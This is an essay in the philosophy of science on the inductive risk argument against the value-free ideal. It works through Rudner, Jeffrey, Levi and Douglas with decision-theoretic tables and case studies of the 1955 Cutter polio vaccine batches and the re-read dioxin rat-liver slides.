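# The inductive risk argument and the value-free ideal of science

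## The value-free ideal and the risk of error

The value-free ideal of science is the norm that moral, social and political values should not influence whether a scientist accepts a claim. The main objection to it is the argument from inductive risk, which can be illustrated by toxicologists who have to say whether a chemical causes cancer. If they wrongly report that it is safe, people whom regulation would have protected fall ill. If they wrongly report that it causes cancer, companies pay for controls that protect nobody. No set of studies rules out both mistakes, so the toxicologists must decide how much evidence is enough. According to the argument, they cannot decide this responsibly without weighing the possible illness against the possible expense.

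### What the ideal excludes

The usual wording of the ideal comes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who formulated it in 2009 to reject it. In her definition, which Elliott quotes in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal*, the judgments scientists use to evaluate and accept results should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

The value-free ideal is a norm, and its defenders admit that scientists often fall short of it. Such failures do not refute the ideal, just as thefts do not refute the rule against stealing. Brown, who argues against the ideal in the survey *For Values in Science*, grants that it might be worth pursuing even if nobody could attain it. Opponents therefore have to show that scientists should not aim at value-freedom even if they could reach it.

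The ideal applies only to the assessment of claims. It allows a researcher to study cancer because she wants to save lives, an ethics committee to forbid an experiment because it would injure the subjects, and a government to consult its values when it acts on the results. Philosophers often distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists choose questions and frame hypotheses, from the context of justification, in which they judge whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. Most defenders want to exclude social values only from the context of justification, though Elliott suggests that Michael Polanyi and Percy Bridgman, both working scientists, may also have wanted to exclude them from the choice of problems in pure research.

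The value-free ideal allows some values even in justification. An epistemic value is a feature that scientists prize because it indicates or promotes truth, such as predictive accuracy. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social, political or commercial good, such as public health or profit. The ideal excludes only non-epistemic values, and Elliott and Richards report in *An Introduction to Values and Science* that Douglas has called the label "value-free" somewhat inaccurate for this reason. Philosophers dispute how sharp the division is, but health and money, which are at stake in the toxicologists' verdict, are standard examples of non-epistemic values.

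### Two errors and one threshold

In this debate, accepting a hypothesis means treating it as established, by asserting it, building further research on it or acting on it. This differs from assigning it a probability. A toxicologist can think it 80 per cent likely that a chemical causes cancer without accepting that it does. To decide, she also needs an evidential threshold, which is the strength of evidence or the probability she requires before accepting the claim.

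In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, a false positive is the finding that it does when it does not, and a false negative is the finding that a carcinogen does not cause cancer. Inductive risk is the risk of either error. With a fixed test, a researcher can lower one error rate only by raising the other.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an experiment on rats yields a single score, the excess of tumours in the exposed animals, measured in standard errors (the typical size of chance variation in the result). For a harmless chemical, the scores form a bell curve centred on 0. For a harmful chemical of a given potency, they form the same curve centred on 2. The curves overlap, so a score of 1.5 could come from either chemical. The researchers announce a cancer risk whenever the score exceeds a cut-off *c*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the false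 positive rate is 1 − Φ(*c*) and the false negative rate is Φ(*c* − 2). Raising *c* lowers the false positive rate and increases the false negative rate.

| Cut-off *c* | False positive rate | False negative rate | False negative rate with four times as many rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 63% | 5% |

Using four times as many rats halves the standard error, which moves the second curve out to 4 and makes it possible to keep both error rates low. But larger experiments cost more, as Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) point out in their defence of the ideal, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* The researchers also still have to choose where to put the cut-off.

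The table alone does not settle which row to choose. Decision theory offers one way to choose, which is to assign a loss to each error. Let *A* be the loss from a false positive, *B* the loss from a false negative, and *q* the probability, given all the evidence, that the chemical causes cancer. Declaring the chemical safe then has an expected loss of *qB*, and declaring it dangerous has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*A*. The verdict "dangerous" has the lower expected loss when *q* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *B*). This threshold is 10 per cent if a missed carcinogen is nine times as bad as a needless regulation, and 90 per cent if the needless regulation is nine times as bad. Two toxicologists who weigh the errors in these different ways will reach opposite verdicts even if they agree that *q* is one half. Critics of the ideal do not insist on this formula, and Brown leaves open whether scientists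 should weigh the errors formally or by looser judgment.

### The argument and its critics

Isaac Levi, himself a critic of the argument, set it out in 1960 in four steps, which Brown reproduces. In slightly different words they are:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely confirms or refutes an empirical hypothesis. It only makes the hypothesis more or less probable.
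3. A scientist must therefore decide how probable a hypothesis has to be before she may accept it.
4. That decision depends on how serious a mistake it would be to accept the hypothesis wrongly or to reject it wrongly.

Consequences such as illness and bankruptcy can make a mistake serious. If the premises hold, scientists make non-epistemic value judgments in the very part of their work from which the ideal excludes such judgments. This conclusion concerns only how much evidence to require. A toxicologist who dreads cancer has a reason to ask for less evidence before she calls a chemical dangerous, but no reason to count her dread as part of that evidence.

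Premise 3 follows from the two before it, so critics object to the other premises. Richard Jeffrey denied premise 1 in 1956. On the usual reading of his paper, scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave acceptance to the people who will act on them, a policy now known as deferral. Robert Hudson has repeated the objection, and Tobias Henschen has added that scientists who accept a hypothesis can do so conditionally, stating its probability and the drawbacks of relying on it.

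Hardly anyone rejects premise 2 outright. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, supports it with theories that once seemed secure, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an ether. Some critics instead look for claims so safe that the remaining doubt doesn't matter. Hugh Lacey applies the ideal to textbook knowledge, which scientists "hold" only after all legitimate doubt has gone. Brown answers that most research of any social importance must deliver results long before then. Gregor Betz recommends hedging, in which scientists weaken a claim until the available evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt. A toxicologist who says only that a chemical might cause cancer runs almost no risk of error. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, objects that policy makers can do little with such a statement.

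Premise 4 is the hardest to assess. Levi distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. On that view, the cost of regulating a harmless chemical is relevant to whether to regulate it, but not to whether it is harmless. Uygun Tunç and Tunç go further, arguing that science's own standards are enough to set thresholds that are not arbitrary, and that appealing to social values would weaken the justification of a result because disagreements about such values hinder rational consensus. They also observe that a statistical cut-off determines only whether researchers treat a pattern in the data as real. Before accepting a substantive claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, scientists require corroboration by several methods.

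That last point is sound, and it is a good objection to treating a verdict as if one row of a table settled it, but it does not remove the problem. Toxicologists with five studies that agree must still decide whether to wait for a sixth, and people remain exposed to the chemical in the meantime. Following a fixed convention does not remove the problem either. In the model above, researchers who always keep the false positive rate at 5 per cent miss more than a third of the harmful chemicals, even if no one has considered whether that is tolerable.

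Still, Levi's four steps do not show why a scientist who must choose a threshold has to consider the consequences of error when choosing it. She could follow the convention or toss a coin. Douglas finds the reason in ordinary morality. Everyone has a duty not to harm others through negligence or recklessness, and scientists are not exempt from it while at work. A scientist therefore ought to consider the predictable consequences of her errors, and where these include deaths or lost livelihoods, she has to weigh non-epistemic goods. Joyce Havstad, who has reconstructed this version of the argument, thinks that critics can plausibly attack only the final step, from the duty to consider consequences to a legitimate role for values inside science. She replies to the coin proposal that a scientist who adopted such an odd procedure would be doing so for the sake of a non-epistemic value.

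Brown considers Douglas's version stronger than the one in Levi's four steps and faults several recent defenders of the ideal for answering only the older version. The moral premise makes the argument harder to escape, but it also limits the argument to cases where scientists can foresee non-epistemic consequences of a mistake, which include much of toxicology but little of cosmology. Elliott and Richards note that the argument also becomes less important as the evidence improves, because error becomes less likely.

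### From Weber to Douglas

The demand for value-freedom is older than the argument against it. The German sociologist Max Weber gave it its classic statement in the early twentieth century. He wanted researchers to be aware of their own values and to study the values of others without passing judgment. In the 1930s and 1940s philosophers drew the distinction between discovery and justification, which Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes as a way to hold science above the brutal cultural differences of the time. The worry about error has a separate origin. William James wrote in 1896 that the commands to believe truth and to shun error are two different laws, and that a person who strictly follows one will often break the other. C. West Churchman brought a related thought into the philosophy of science in 1948. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes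 Value Judgments*, gave it the form that Levi later broke into steps, and used drug safety as one illustration. The name "inductive risk" comes from Carl Hempel, who used it while working out what it means to accept a hypothesis. Douglas took it from a book he published in 1965.

By then, philosophers of science were moving towards the value-free ideal. On Douglas's account, most prominent philosophers at the start of the Second World War thought the older forms of the ideal unworkable. Cold War pressures and the wish to make philosophy of science a respectable discipline then produced a new form, which philosophers widely accepted by the mid-1960s. It rested on the assumption that scientists may act as if they were morally autonomous from society and need not consider the broader consequences of their work. Douglas (2000) revived the inductive risk argument in *Inductive risk and values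 in science*. She used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that non-epistemic values belong in the internal stages of research wherever scientists should consider the non-epistemic consequences of error.

### The present balance of opinion

Most specialists now reject the ideal. Elliott calls rejection the dominant position among philosophers of science, and Brown reports a near consensus among those who work on science and values. Both oppose the ideal, and people who specialise in values in science may be readier than other philosophers to find them there. But Sikorski (2024), who defends the ideal, also concedes in *Values, bias and replicability* that philosophers of science widely consider it obsolete. Sikorski argues that rejecting it would legitimise practices that have helped to cause the replication crisis, the failure of many published findings to hold up when others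 repeat the work.

The minority is active, and its members defend the ideal in different ways. Some defend it on political grounds, because citizens with different values all have to rely on the same science. Hudson (2025), in *Meta-Problems for the Values in Science Thesis*, applies the arguments against the ideal to those arguments themselves. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga concede that values should sometimes play a role in scientific reasoning and maintain only that scientists should typically act as if science ought to be value-free. Brown doubts that this still counts as a defence, because he thinks anyone who lets non-epistemic values into the assessment of evidence at any point has given up the ideal.

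Elliott also rejects the ideal as Douglas defined it, but he thinks the label covers several positions, which differ over which values scientists should keep out, whose values these are and at what stage of the work. He traces this view to a 2013 workshop, where Brown asked him whether he had really abandoned the ideal, given that he wanted to let social values influence what scientists accept but not what they believe. Elliott decided that he had, reasoning that scientists virtually always accept claims in order to guide action.

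## The polio vaccine batch: accepting hypotheses or reporting probabilities

A manufacturer tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus in it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the whole batch is safe. On Rudner's view, a scientist must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept that the batch is safe, and this decision is partly ethical. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the vaccine example to argue that the scientist should instead state how probable it is that the batch is safe and leave the decision to the people who will use the vaccine.

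### Toxic drugs and belt buckles

Rudner began by setting aside three arguments for values in science that he thought too weak: that the decision to have a science at all is a value judgment, that scientists need values to choose their problems, and that scientists are human beings whose preferences affect everything they do. Defenders of value-freedom could reply that the first two kinds of decision come before the research begins, and that personal bias is a fault scientists should try to reduce. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgment within scientific method itself, which even a perfect scientist would have to make.

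Rudner located the value judgment in the decision that the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. He held that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be "in the typically ethical sense". He compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. He argued that we would demand much more confidence about the drug because a mistake about it would be far graver by our moral standards.

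Both examples come from manufacturing, where someone must decide whether to ship the goods, but Rudner claimed that the point is general. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that detonating the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. He also drew support from statistics, where a statistician must choose a significance level before testing a hypothesis. This level limits how often the test will reject a true hypothesis. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent.

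Rudner claimed that an adequate account of scientific method must include the acceptance of hypotheses, and that acceptance entails a value judgment. He left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out whether working scientists consciously weigh the consequences of error. Scientists who make this value judgment haphazardly, he argued, leave an essential part of their method out of control. He wanted them to pursue objectivity by becoming precise about which value judgments they make and which they ought to make, and he thought this would eventually require a science of ethics.

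### The same batch for monkeys and children

Jeffrey, who wrote his paper at Carl Hempel's suggestion, agreed with Rudner that scientists must make value judgments if their job is to accept hypotheses, but he denied that this is their job.

Jeffrey argued that people can act on a probable hypothesis without treating it as certain. He thought that a doctor who inoculates a child is doing something more like placing a bet than accepting as certain that the vaccine contains no live virus. Suppose a skater thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake will hold her, and she would enjoy skating exactly as much as she would dislike a soaking. If each counts as one unit, her expected gain from trying the ice is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for staying on the shore. She should therefore skate, even though she isn't certain the ice will hold. It can even be rational to act on a hypothesis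 that is probably false. Jeffrey cites Socrates, who argued that people should inquire even if they may be unable to gain knowledge. If knowledge is valuable enough, a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining it is worth the effort.

Jeffrey supposes that a clean sample from a batch of polio vaccine gives some definite probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is good. He then imagines a batch of ball bearings for roller skates, with a clean sample that makes it equally probable that all the bearings are good. So far he agrees with Rudner that we might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine. But the hypothesis that the vaccine is free of live virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or, say, pet monkeys. The probability might be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children, although the hypothesis and the evidence are the same.

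Jeffrey gives no figures for the batch, but it is easy to supply some. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus and *p* its probability. To accept *H* here is to use the batch, and to reject *H* is to throw it away. Let *L*₁ be the loss from accepting *H* when it is false and *L*₂ the loss from rejecting *H* when it is true, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Accepting *H* then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*₁, and rejecting it has an expected loss of *pL*₂. Comparing the two, as in the toxicologists' case, shows that accepting is better when

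*p* > *L*₁/(*L*₁ + *L*₂).

Only the ratio of the two losses affects the answer. The next table uses invented ratios, with *p* fixed at 0.95 and losses measured in units of *L*₂, so wrongly discarding a good batch is always a loss of 1.

| Use | *L*₁ : *L*₂ | Threshold | Expected loss if accepted | Expected loss if rejected | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings for skates | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 | Accept |
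| Vaccine for monkeys | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Accept |
| Vaccine for children | 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 49.95 | 0.95 | Reject |

Rudner contrasts bearings with children, but Jeffrey's point depends on a veterinarian and a physician asking about the same batch of vaccine, one for monkeys and the other for children. When *p* is 0.95, anyone for whom live virus would be less than 19 times as bad as a wasted batch should use the batch, and anyone for whom it would be worse than that should not. A scientist who announces a single verdict will therefore mislead one group or the other.

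The scientist could adopt the strictest threshold that anybody needs. Jeffrey rejects this because the verdict would then be wrong for everyone with less at stake. With the figures in the table, a threshold of 0.999 makes the veterinarian discard a batch she should have used, and her expected loss rises from 0.45 to 0.95. Using the veterinarian's threshold instead would raise the physician's expected loss from 0.95 to 49.95. The second mistake is clearly worse, but the scientist can avoid both by giving each user the probability and letting her apply her own threshold. Jeffrey also allows the scientist to decide separately for each use. He objects only to accepting or rejecting the hypothesis once and for all. He thinks this objection is even stronger for scientific laws, because they bear on so many different choices that it makes no sense to speak of a single loss from wrongly accepting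 one.

A decision rule that does not use probabilities such as 0.95 would not avoid the problem. Many statisticians in Jeffrey's day held that often nobody can justify a numerical probability for a hypothesis, because calculating it requires a probability from before the test. For such cases, Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, under which the experimenter chooses the procedure with the smallest worst-case risk. But the risks still depend on what the vaccine is for, so the rule may lead to one procedure for children and another for monkeys. Jeffrey also thought minimax too pessimistic for general use, since people who follow it behave as if nature were trying to hurt them.

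### The Cutter incident

The year before Jeffrey's paper appeared, American children received polio vaccine that contained live virus even though it had passed its safety tests. Jeffrey does not mention the incident, but it is a real counterpart to his example.

The United States licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the same day it was announced to be safe. According to DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation*, reports of polio cases linked to the vaccine were circulating by 25 April. Investigators traced most of the defective doses to Cutter Laboratories, one of six approved manufacturers, which recalled its vaccine on 27 April. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a history of public distrust of vaccines, records that several batches had passed the mandatory tests but contained active virus, which should have been inactivated.

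*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the fullest count. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine. Around 120,000 of the doses were contaminated, and most of these went to children in grade school. At least 220,000 people came into contact with the virus, including 100,000 who lived with a vaccinated child. The outbreak left 164 people with severe paralysis and killed ten. Doctors in Idaho recorded 88 polio cases, compared with a typical 11 in the same months of earlier years, and investigators attributed 84 of the 88 to the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also reports ten deaths but counts 200 people permanently disabled, perhaps because it includes milder paralysis.

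A bad batch can easily yield a clean sample. Suppose that one dose in every 1,000 contains live virus and that inspectors test 1,000 doses chosen at random. The chance that they find no live virus is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, assuming the test always detects it. If the test sometimes misses live virus, the chance of a false all-clear is higher.

The deaths do not prove that anyone set the evidential threshold too low. If the tests were less sensitive than officials believed, the officials overestimated *p*, and even a threshold of 0.999 might not have prevented the deaths. Delay would also have done harm, because polio was already paralysing and killing children, so *L*₂ included that harm as well as the cost of wasted vaccine. But the incident does show that some practical decisions cannot be left to each user. Parents received a licensed vaccine with no probability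 attached, and had no good way to calculate their own threshold. Someone had to decide for them whether the evidence was good enough for a use that everybody knew in advance.

### Reporting a probability

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. If accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgment, so does accepting this one. A scientist who reports that the vaccine is 95 per cent likely to be safe may be wrong about that figure, and her mistake may injure the same children.

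Jeffrey answered that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting hypotheses about vaccines, and for the same reasons. He nevertheless took the objection seriously and named it as one of the weightiest difficulties for the first of three assumptions or features that he himself found troubling in his view:

- The view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly a given body of evidence confirms a hypothesis.
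- Even with such a theory, scientists would find it very hard to apply in practice.
- The view bears no resemblance to science as we ordinarily conceive it. Textbooks of electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation beside each.

He admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to the probabilistic account of science, but insisted that they could not save the account on which scientists accept hypotheses. He was right about that much, because the physician and the veterinarian would still need different verdicts.

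One way to support Jeffrey's answer would be to show that logic alone determines how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to develop a theory in which a scientist could calculate the degree of confirmation from just the evidence and the hypothesis. But Jeffrey pointed out in a footnote that Carnap's theory allows many different confirmation functions, and that Carnap himself called the choice among them a practical decision.

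Heather Douglas thinks that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress. If a scientist may not accept that the probability is 95 per cent, she must assign a probability to that claim, then a probability to the new claim, and so on. Tobias Henschen replied in 2021 that the series soon ends in practice. In an experiment on rats, researchers can give a probability to the hypothesis, then to the statistical assumptions behind that figure, and then to the soundness of the design and the diagnoses. After that, he says, they have nothing further to assess, and they don't have to accept anything at any stage.

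The arithmetic of probability supports Henschen, because doubts about a test can be included in the final figure. Suppose that, after seeing the clean result, the inspectors think it 90 per cent likely that their test works properly. If it does, the batch is 99 per cent likely to be safe. If it does not, the result is worthless and the batch is only 50 per cent likely to be safe. The overall probability is then

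0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941.

The inspectors have allowed for the possibility that the test is faulty without accepting either that it works or that it fails. Rudner was therefore too quick to equate having a degree of confidence with accepting a hypothesis about that degree of confidence. For example, a person can be fairly confident that it will rain without accepting any hypothesis about how confident she is.

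Once the inspectors had a figure of 90 per cent, they still had to decide whether to report it or spend another month checking the test it came from. Another month might reveal a fault, but it might also leave children without a good vaccine at the start of a polio season. The decision to stop checking and publish therefore has foreseeable consequences, even when the inspectors publish only a probability. Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they put probabilities on their projections. Rudner's reply fails as a logical argument about belief, but it identifies a real choice for anyone who must produce a number by a deadline.

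### Hempel on rules of acceptance

Hempel took a position between Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Science and Human Values* (1960, reprinted in his 1965 book), he distinguished several senses in which scientific knowledge might presuppose values. A scientist's preferences help explain why she studies a particular topic, but they do not support her conclusions. Hempel imagines a scientist who argues that a belt of radiation surrounds the earth. She cites rocket measurements and some established theories, then adds the judgment that it is good to ascertain the truth. Her colleagues would dismiss this judgment as irrelevant because it neither supports nor undermines the hypothesis.

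He thought that values do have a place in the rules by which scientists decide what to accept. A full account of scientific method, he wrote, would include rules of confirmation, which specify what evidence supports a hypothesis and perhaps how strongly, and rules of acceptance, which specify how much support a hypothesis needs before it enters the body of scientific knowledge. Scientists who apply a rule of acceptance may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Nobody can say whether the rule is adequate without saying how good or bad each of these outcomes would be, so justifying the rule requires value judgments.

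These values need not be moral. Hempel thought that when a hypothesis will guide a specific action, as in industrial quality control, people can often express the values as monetary gains and losses. In pure research, with no application in view, he found it much harder to say what the four outcomes are worth. But he thought that the standards of pure science reflect the general aim of building up an increasingly reliable, extensive and theoretically organised body of information about the world. People who wanted an emotionally reassuring world view would have no reason to insist, as scientists do, that beliefs agree closely with the evidence. The values that justify scientific standards of acceptance would now be called epistemic.

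Hempel's position fits the same formula for the threshold. In pure research, *L*₁ is the damage done by adding a false statement to the body of knowledge, and *L*₂ is the loss of a true statement that would have extended it. The threshold still depends on a ratio of losses, but those losses do not include illness or bankruptcy. This is a good reason to doubt Rudner's claim that acceptance always requires an ethical judgment. It does not support the value-free ideal in the vaccine case, because testing a batch for release is quality control, and Hempel never suggested that epistemic values alone could govern it. His division is also hard to apply to research with more than one purpose. For example, a virologist may study a new way of inactivating a virus out of curiosity while knowing that manufacturers will use her results.

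### Levi on belief and action

Isaac Levi (1960), in *Must the scientist make value judgements?*, defended two assumptions that he found in a remark by the statistician Karl Pearson. The first is that scientists aim to make judgments, which means accepting or rejecting hypotheses. The second is that the rules of scientific inference forbid them to let their own attitudes, preferences and values affect how they assess their inferences. Rudner accepted the first assumption and rejected the second, while Jeffrey did the reverse. Levi compared the retreat to probabilities to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis", a phrase that Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, quotes from Levi's article.

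Levi's main point is that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it. A virologist may conclude that a batch of vaccine is free of live virus without committing to injecting children with it. This blocks Jeffrey's argument as well as Rudner's. If accepting a hypothesis means believing it, the virologist can accept it once and for all, and the physician and the veterinarian can still make different decisions.

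Audi develops the point with Rudner's drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, plan further tests and still refuse to support its general use. According to Audi, scientific acceptance typically includes a belief in the hypothesis and a belief about how well the evidence supports it. Someone who thinks the evidence only just justifies her belief has good reason not to risk much on it.

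The virologist still needs to know how much evidence is enough for belief. Levi answered that scientists are bound by shared standards of inference, which he called canons. He granted that committing to these canons may itself be a value judgment, but claimed that a scientist who has committed to them need make no further value judgments when she assesses a hypothesis. She must use some minimum probability, but her own preferences, or those of the people she works for, need not determine it.

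Levi left open whether the canons are precise enough to give every investigator the same minimum. If they are not, two virologists could follow them faithfully and still disagree about the vaccine, and something other than the canons would have to explain the disagreement. Audi replies that value-neutrality does not require such precision, and that it would be enough if scientists largely agreed on whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis and which of two hypotheses it supports better. People sometimes disagree about whether a borderline shade is blue, but this does not make colour a matter of moral judgment. He is right that a vague standard need not be a moral one. But he concedes that there may be several rational sets of criteria for acceptance, and he does not show that scientists can always choose among them on epistemic grounds.

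James Gaa had raised a more practical objection in 1977. He described a scientist who studies a freshwater lake and is satisfied with her results by the standards of her field. An official must decide what to do about nuisance algae in the lake. An error would be much worse for the official than for the scientist, but if science is independent of morality, the scientist has no reason to collect more data for the official's sake. Gaa concluded that in such cases a scientist, acting purely as a scientist, ought to act unethically. Audi answers that nobody is purely a scientist. The person who studies the lake has ordinary moral duties, which may include finding out more for the official if she can. He adds that the official should want her findings to come from an inquiry that aims only at the truth.

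Audi's account is a reasonable description of how a conscientious scientist might work, but he concedes that the possible harm from an error may properly affect how long she goes on collecting evidence. He and Levi can still deny that it affects what she accepts, and they can attribute her extra effort to her duties as a person. But Douglas's version of the argument from inductive risk also starts from duties that scientists have as persons. A defender of Levi therefore has to show that these duties end when the scientist decides what to conclude from her data.

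### How far the objections reach

Henschen thinks that the defenders of Rudner's argument have failed to refute either Jeffrey or Levi, and he concludes only that people place too much trust in the argument. He does not claim to have shown that science is free of values, or that Jeffrey and Levi are both right. They can't both be right, since Levi says that scientists must decide what to believe and Jeffrey says that they should not accept hypotheses at all.

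In defence of Jeffrey, he considers the complaint by Douglas and Torsten Wilholt that scientists share responsibility for what others do with their results and so cannot avoid deciding what to accept. He takes his answer from Gerhard Schurz, who uses the example of earthquakes. Seismologists who think it 95 per cent likely that no major earthquake will strike in the next few days should not tell residents they are safe. They should tell residents to leave if they consider being caught at home at least 20 times as bad as an unnecessary evacuation. Schurz has in mind the Italian experts who stood trial after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 for reassuring the public beforehand. A court convicted them, and most later won their appeals.

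Advice of this kind would suit the physician and the veterinarian well. If the batch had a 95 per cent probability of being free of live virus, the laboratory could tell each of them to use it only if live virus would be less than 19 times as bad as a wasted batch. The advice would suit a national vaccination programme less well, because one body has to choose a ratio for hundreds of thousands of families. Jeffrey could reply that this body acts as a regulator, even if all its members are virologists. That reply protects the value-free ideal by placing the decision outside science. Jeffrey's argument does not address the institutional question of whether regulators are better placed than scientists to make that decision.

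Henschen defends Levi by citing the discovery of the Higgs boson, which physicists announced in 2012. They required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one like it only about once in 3.5 million trials. Henschen attributes this strict standard to technical concerns, not to concerns about anyone's health or income. Physicists who search in many places are likely to find a fluke in one of them, their statistical models may be slightly wrong, and a false discovery would misdirect later research. He concludes from such cases that a scientist who seeks only the truth should treat a false claim of discovery as the worst error, suspend judgment whenever the evidence falls short, and leave practical decisions to the authorities. He believes this rule also works in toxicology and the testing of medicines.

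The rule is much less helpful with a batch of vaccine. Neither "this batch is clean" nor "this batch is contaminated" would be a scientific discovery, so the inspector cannot use the rule to decide which error to guard against. Henschen himself is unsure how to apply it to a question such as whether a consignment of tulip bulbs contains a given mixture of colours, and testing a batch of vaccine is more like that task than like particle physics. Suspending judgment also has practical effects here, because a batch the inspector declines to judge will normally stay in the warehouse. Levi's reply is weakest for the kind of routine testing from which Rudner took his examples.

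Jeffrey has the stronger argument on the general question. A scientist whose results will have many uses can report a probability, and often should, because no single verdict would suit everyone. Rudner is right about the inspector who must release or withhold a batch of vaccine for children, and Jeffrey left room for this when he allowed scientists to decide case by case. Their dispute concerns only the last step of an inquiry. Before the inspector reports any probability, she has to decide how to draw the sample and what to count as a sign of live virus, and she can make mistakes there too.

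## Dioxin in rats: value judgments before the verdict

Douglas built her case against the value-free ideal on mistakes that scientists can make long before they state a conclusion. Carl Hempel had considered inductive risk only at the point where scientists accept a hypothesis. Douglas argued that they also face it when they choose a method, record their observations and interpret the results. Her example is the pollutant dioxin, which contaminates some herbicides. Pathologists examined the rat livers from one experiment three times and reported a different number of tumours each time.

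### Three readings of the same livers

Toxicologists at Dow Chemical, led by Richard Kociba, published the experiment in 1978. For two years, close to a rat's lifespan, they fed rats dioxin at daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight. Each dose group had 50 males and 50 females. The females showed a detectable increase in liver tumours, but the males did not. The slides of the females' livers became central to the limits regulators set on dioxin in the environment.

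In 1980 the pathologist Robert Squire re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a Pathology Working Group of seven experts read them again at the paper industry's request. The counts below include benign growths as well as cancers. They come from EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft review of research on TCDD, the most toxic form of dioxin.

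| Daily dose (ng/kg) | Kociba, 1978 | Squire, 1980 | Working Group, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 (10%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |
| 1 | 3 of 50 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| 10 | 18 of 50 (36%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 100 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 33 of 47 (70%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |

In every pathologist's reading, 10 nanograms is the lowest dose with a detectable effect. The pathologists therefore agreed that dioxin causes liver tumours in female rats, but disagreed about how many. At the middle dose, Squire counted three times as many as the Working Group did.

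Regulators use the number to estimate how potent dioxin is. At the middle dose, the excess over the undosed rats is 35 percentage points on Squire's reading, 26 on Kociba's and 16 on the Working Group's. If the risk rises in a straight line from zero, a regulator who relies on the Working Group can allow slightly more than twice as much dioxin for the same estimated risk as one who relies on Squire. This is a rough guide because real risk assessments use more elaborate models, but those would also allow more dioxin on the Working Group's reading. Maine relaxed its water-quality standard after the 1990 reading.

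The three counts do not prove that anyone's values influenced the results. The Working Group used newer diagnostic criteria, under which some growths no longer counted as tumours, and such improvements are ordinary in science. Douglas's claim is about what scientists ought to consider when the evidence and the criteria leave a choice open.

### Choosing a significance level

Some rats develop tumours without dioxin, so toxicologists use a significance level to decide when dosed rats have significantly more tumours. The significance level is the false positive rate they are willing to tolerate.

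Suppose that 10 per cent of undosed rats develop a tumour and that a chemical doubles this rate to 20 per cent. Researchers compare 50 dosed rats with 50 undosed ones. The standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is

√(0.1 × 0.9/50 + 0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.071,

or 7.1 percentage points. The true difference of 10 points is therefore only 1.41 standard errors. In a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, researchers who use the 5 per cent level announce an effect when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Under the normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a bell curve, they miss the effect with probability Φ(1.645 − 1.41), or about 59 per cent. The same calculation gives the other rows.

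| Significance level | Excess needed to announce an effect | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.4 points | 82% |
| 5% | 11.6 points | 59% |
| 10% | 9.1 points | 45% |

At the usual 5 per cent level, the researchers are more likely to miss a chemical that doubles the tumour rate than to detect it. Misses harm public health, and false alarms burden industry. Moving from the 5 to the 10 per cent level produces 5 more false alarms for every 100 harmless chemicals and 14 fewer misses for every 100 that double the rate. If the laboratory tests equal numbers of both kinds, the 10 per cent level is better unless a false alarm is at least about three times as bad as a miss.

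The researchers would need about 215 rats per group to keep the false positive rate at 5 per cent and the false negative rate at 10 per cent. Douglas reports that a two-year study with four groups of 50 cost roughly $3 million. At the same price per rat, four groups of 215 would cost nearly $13 million.

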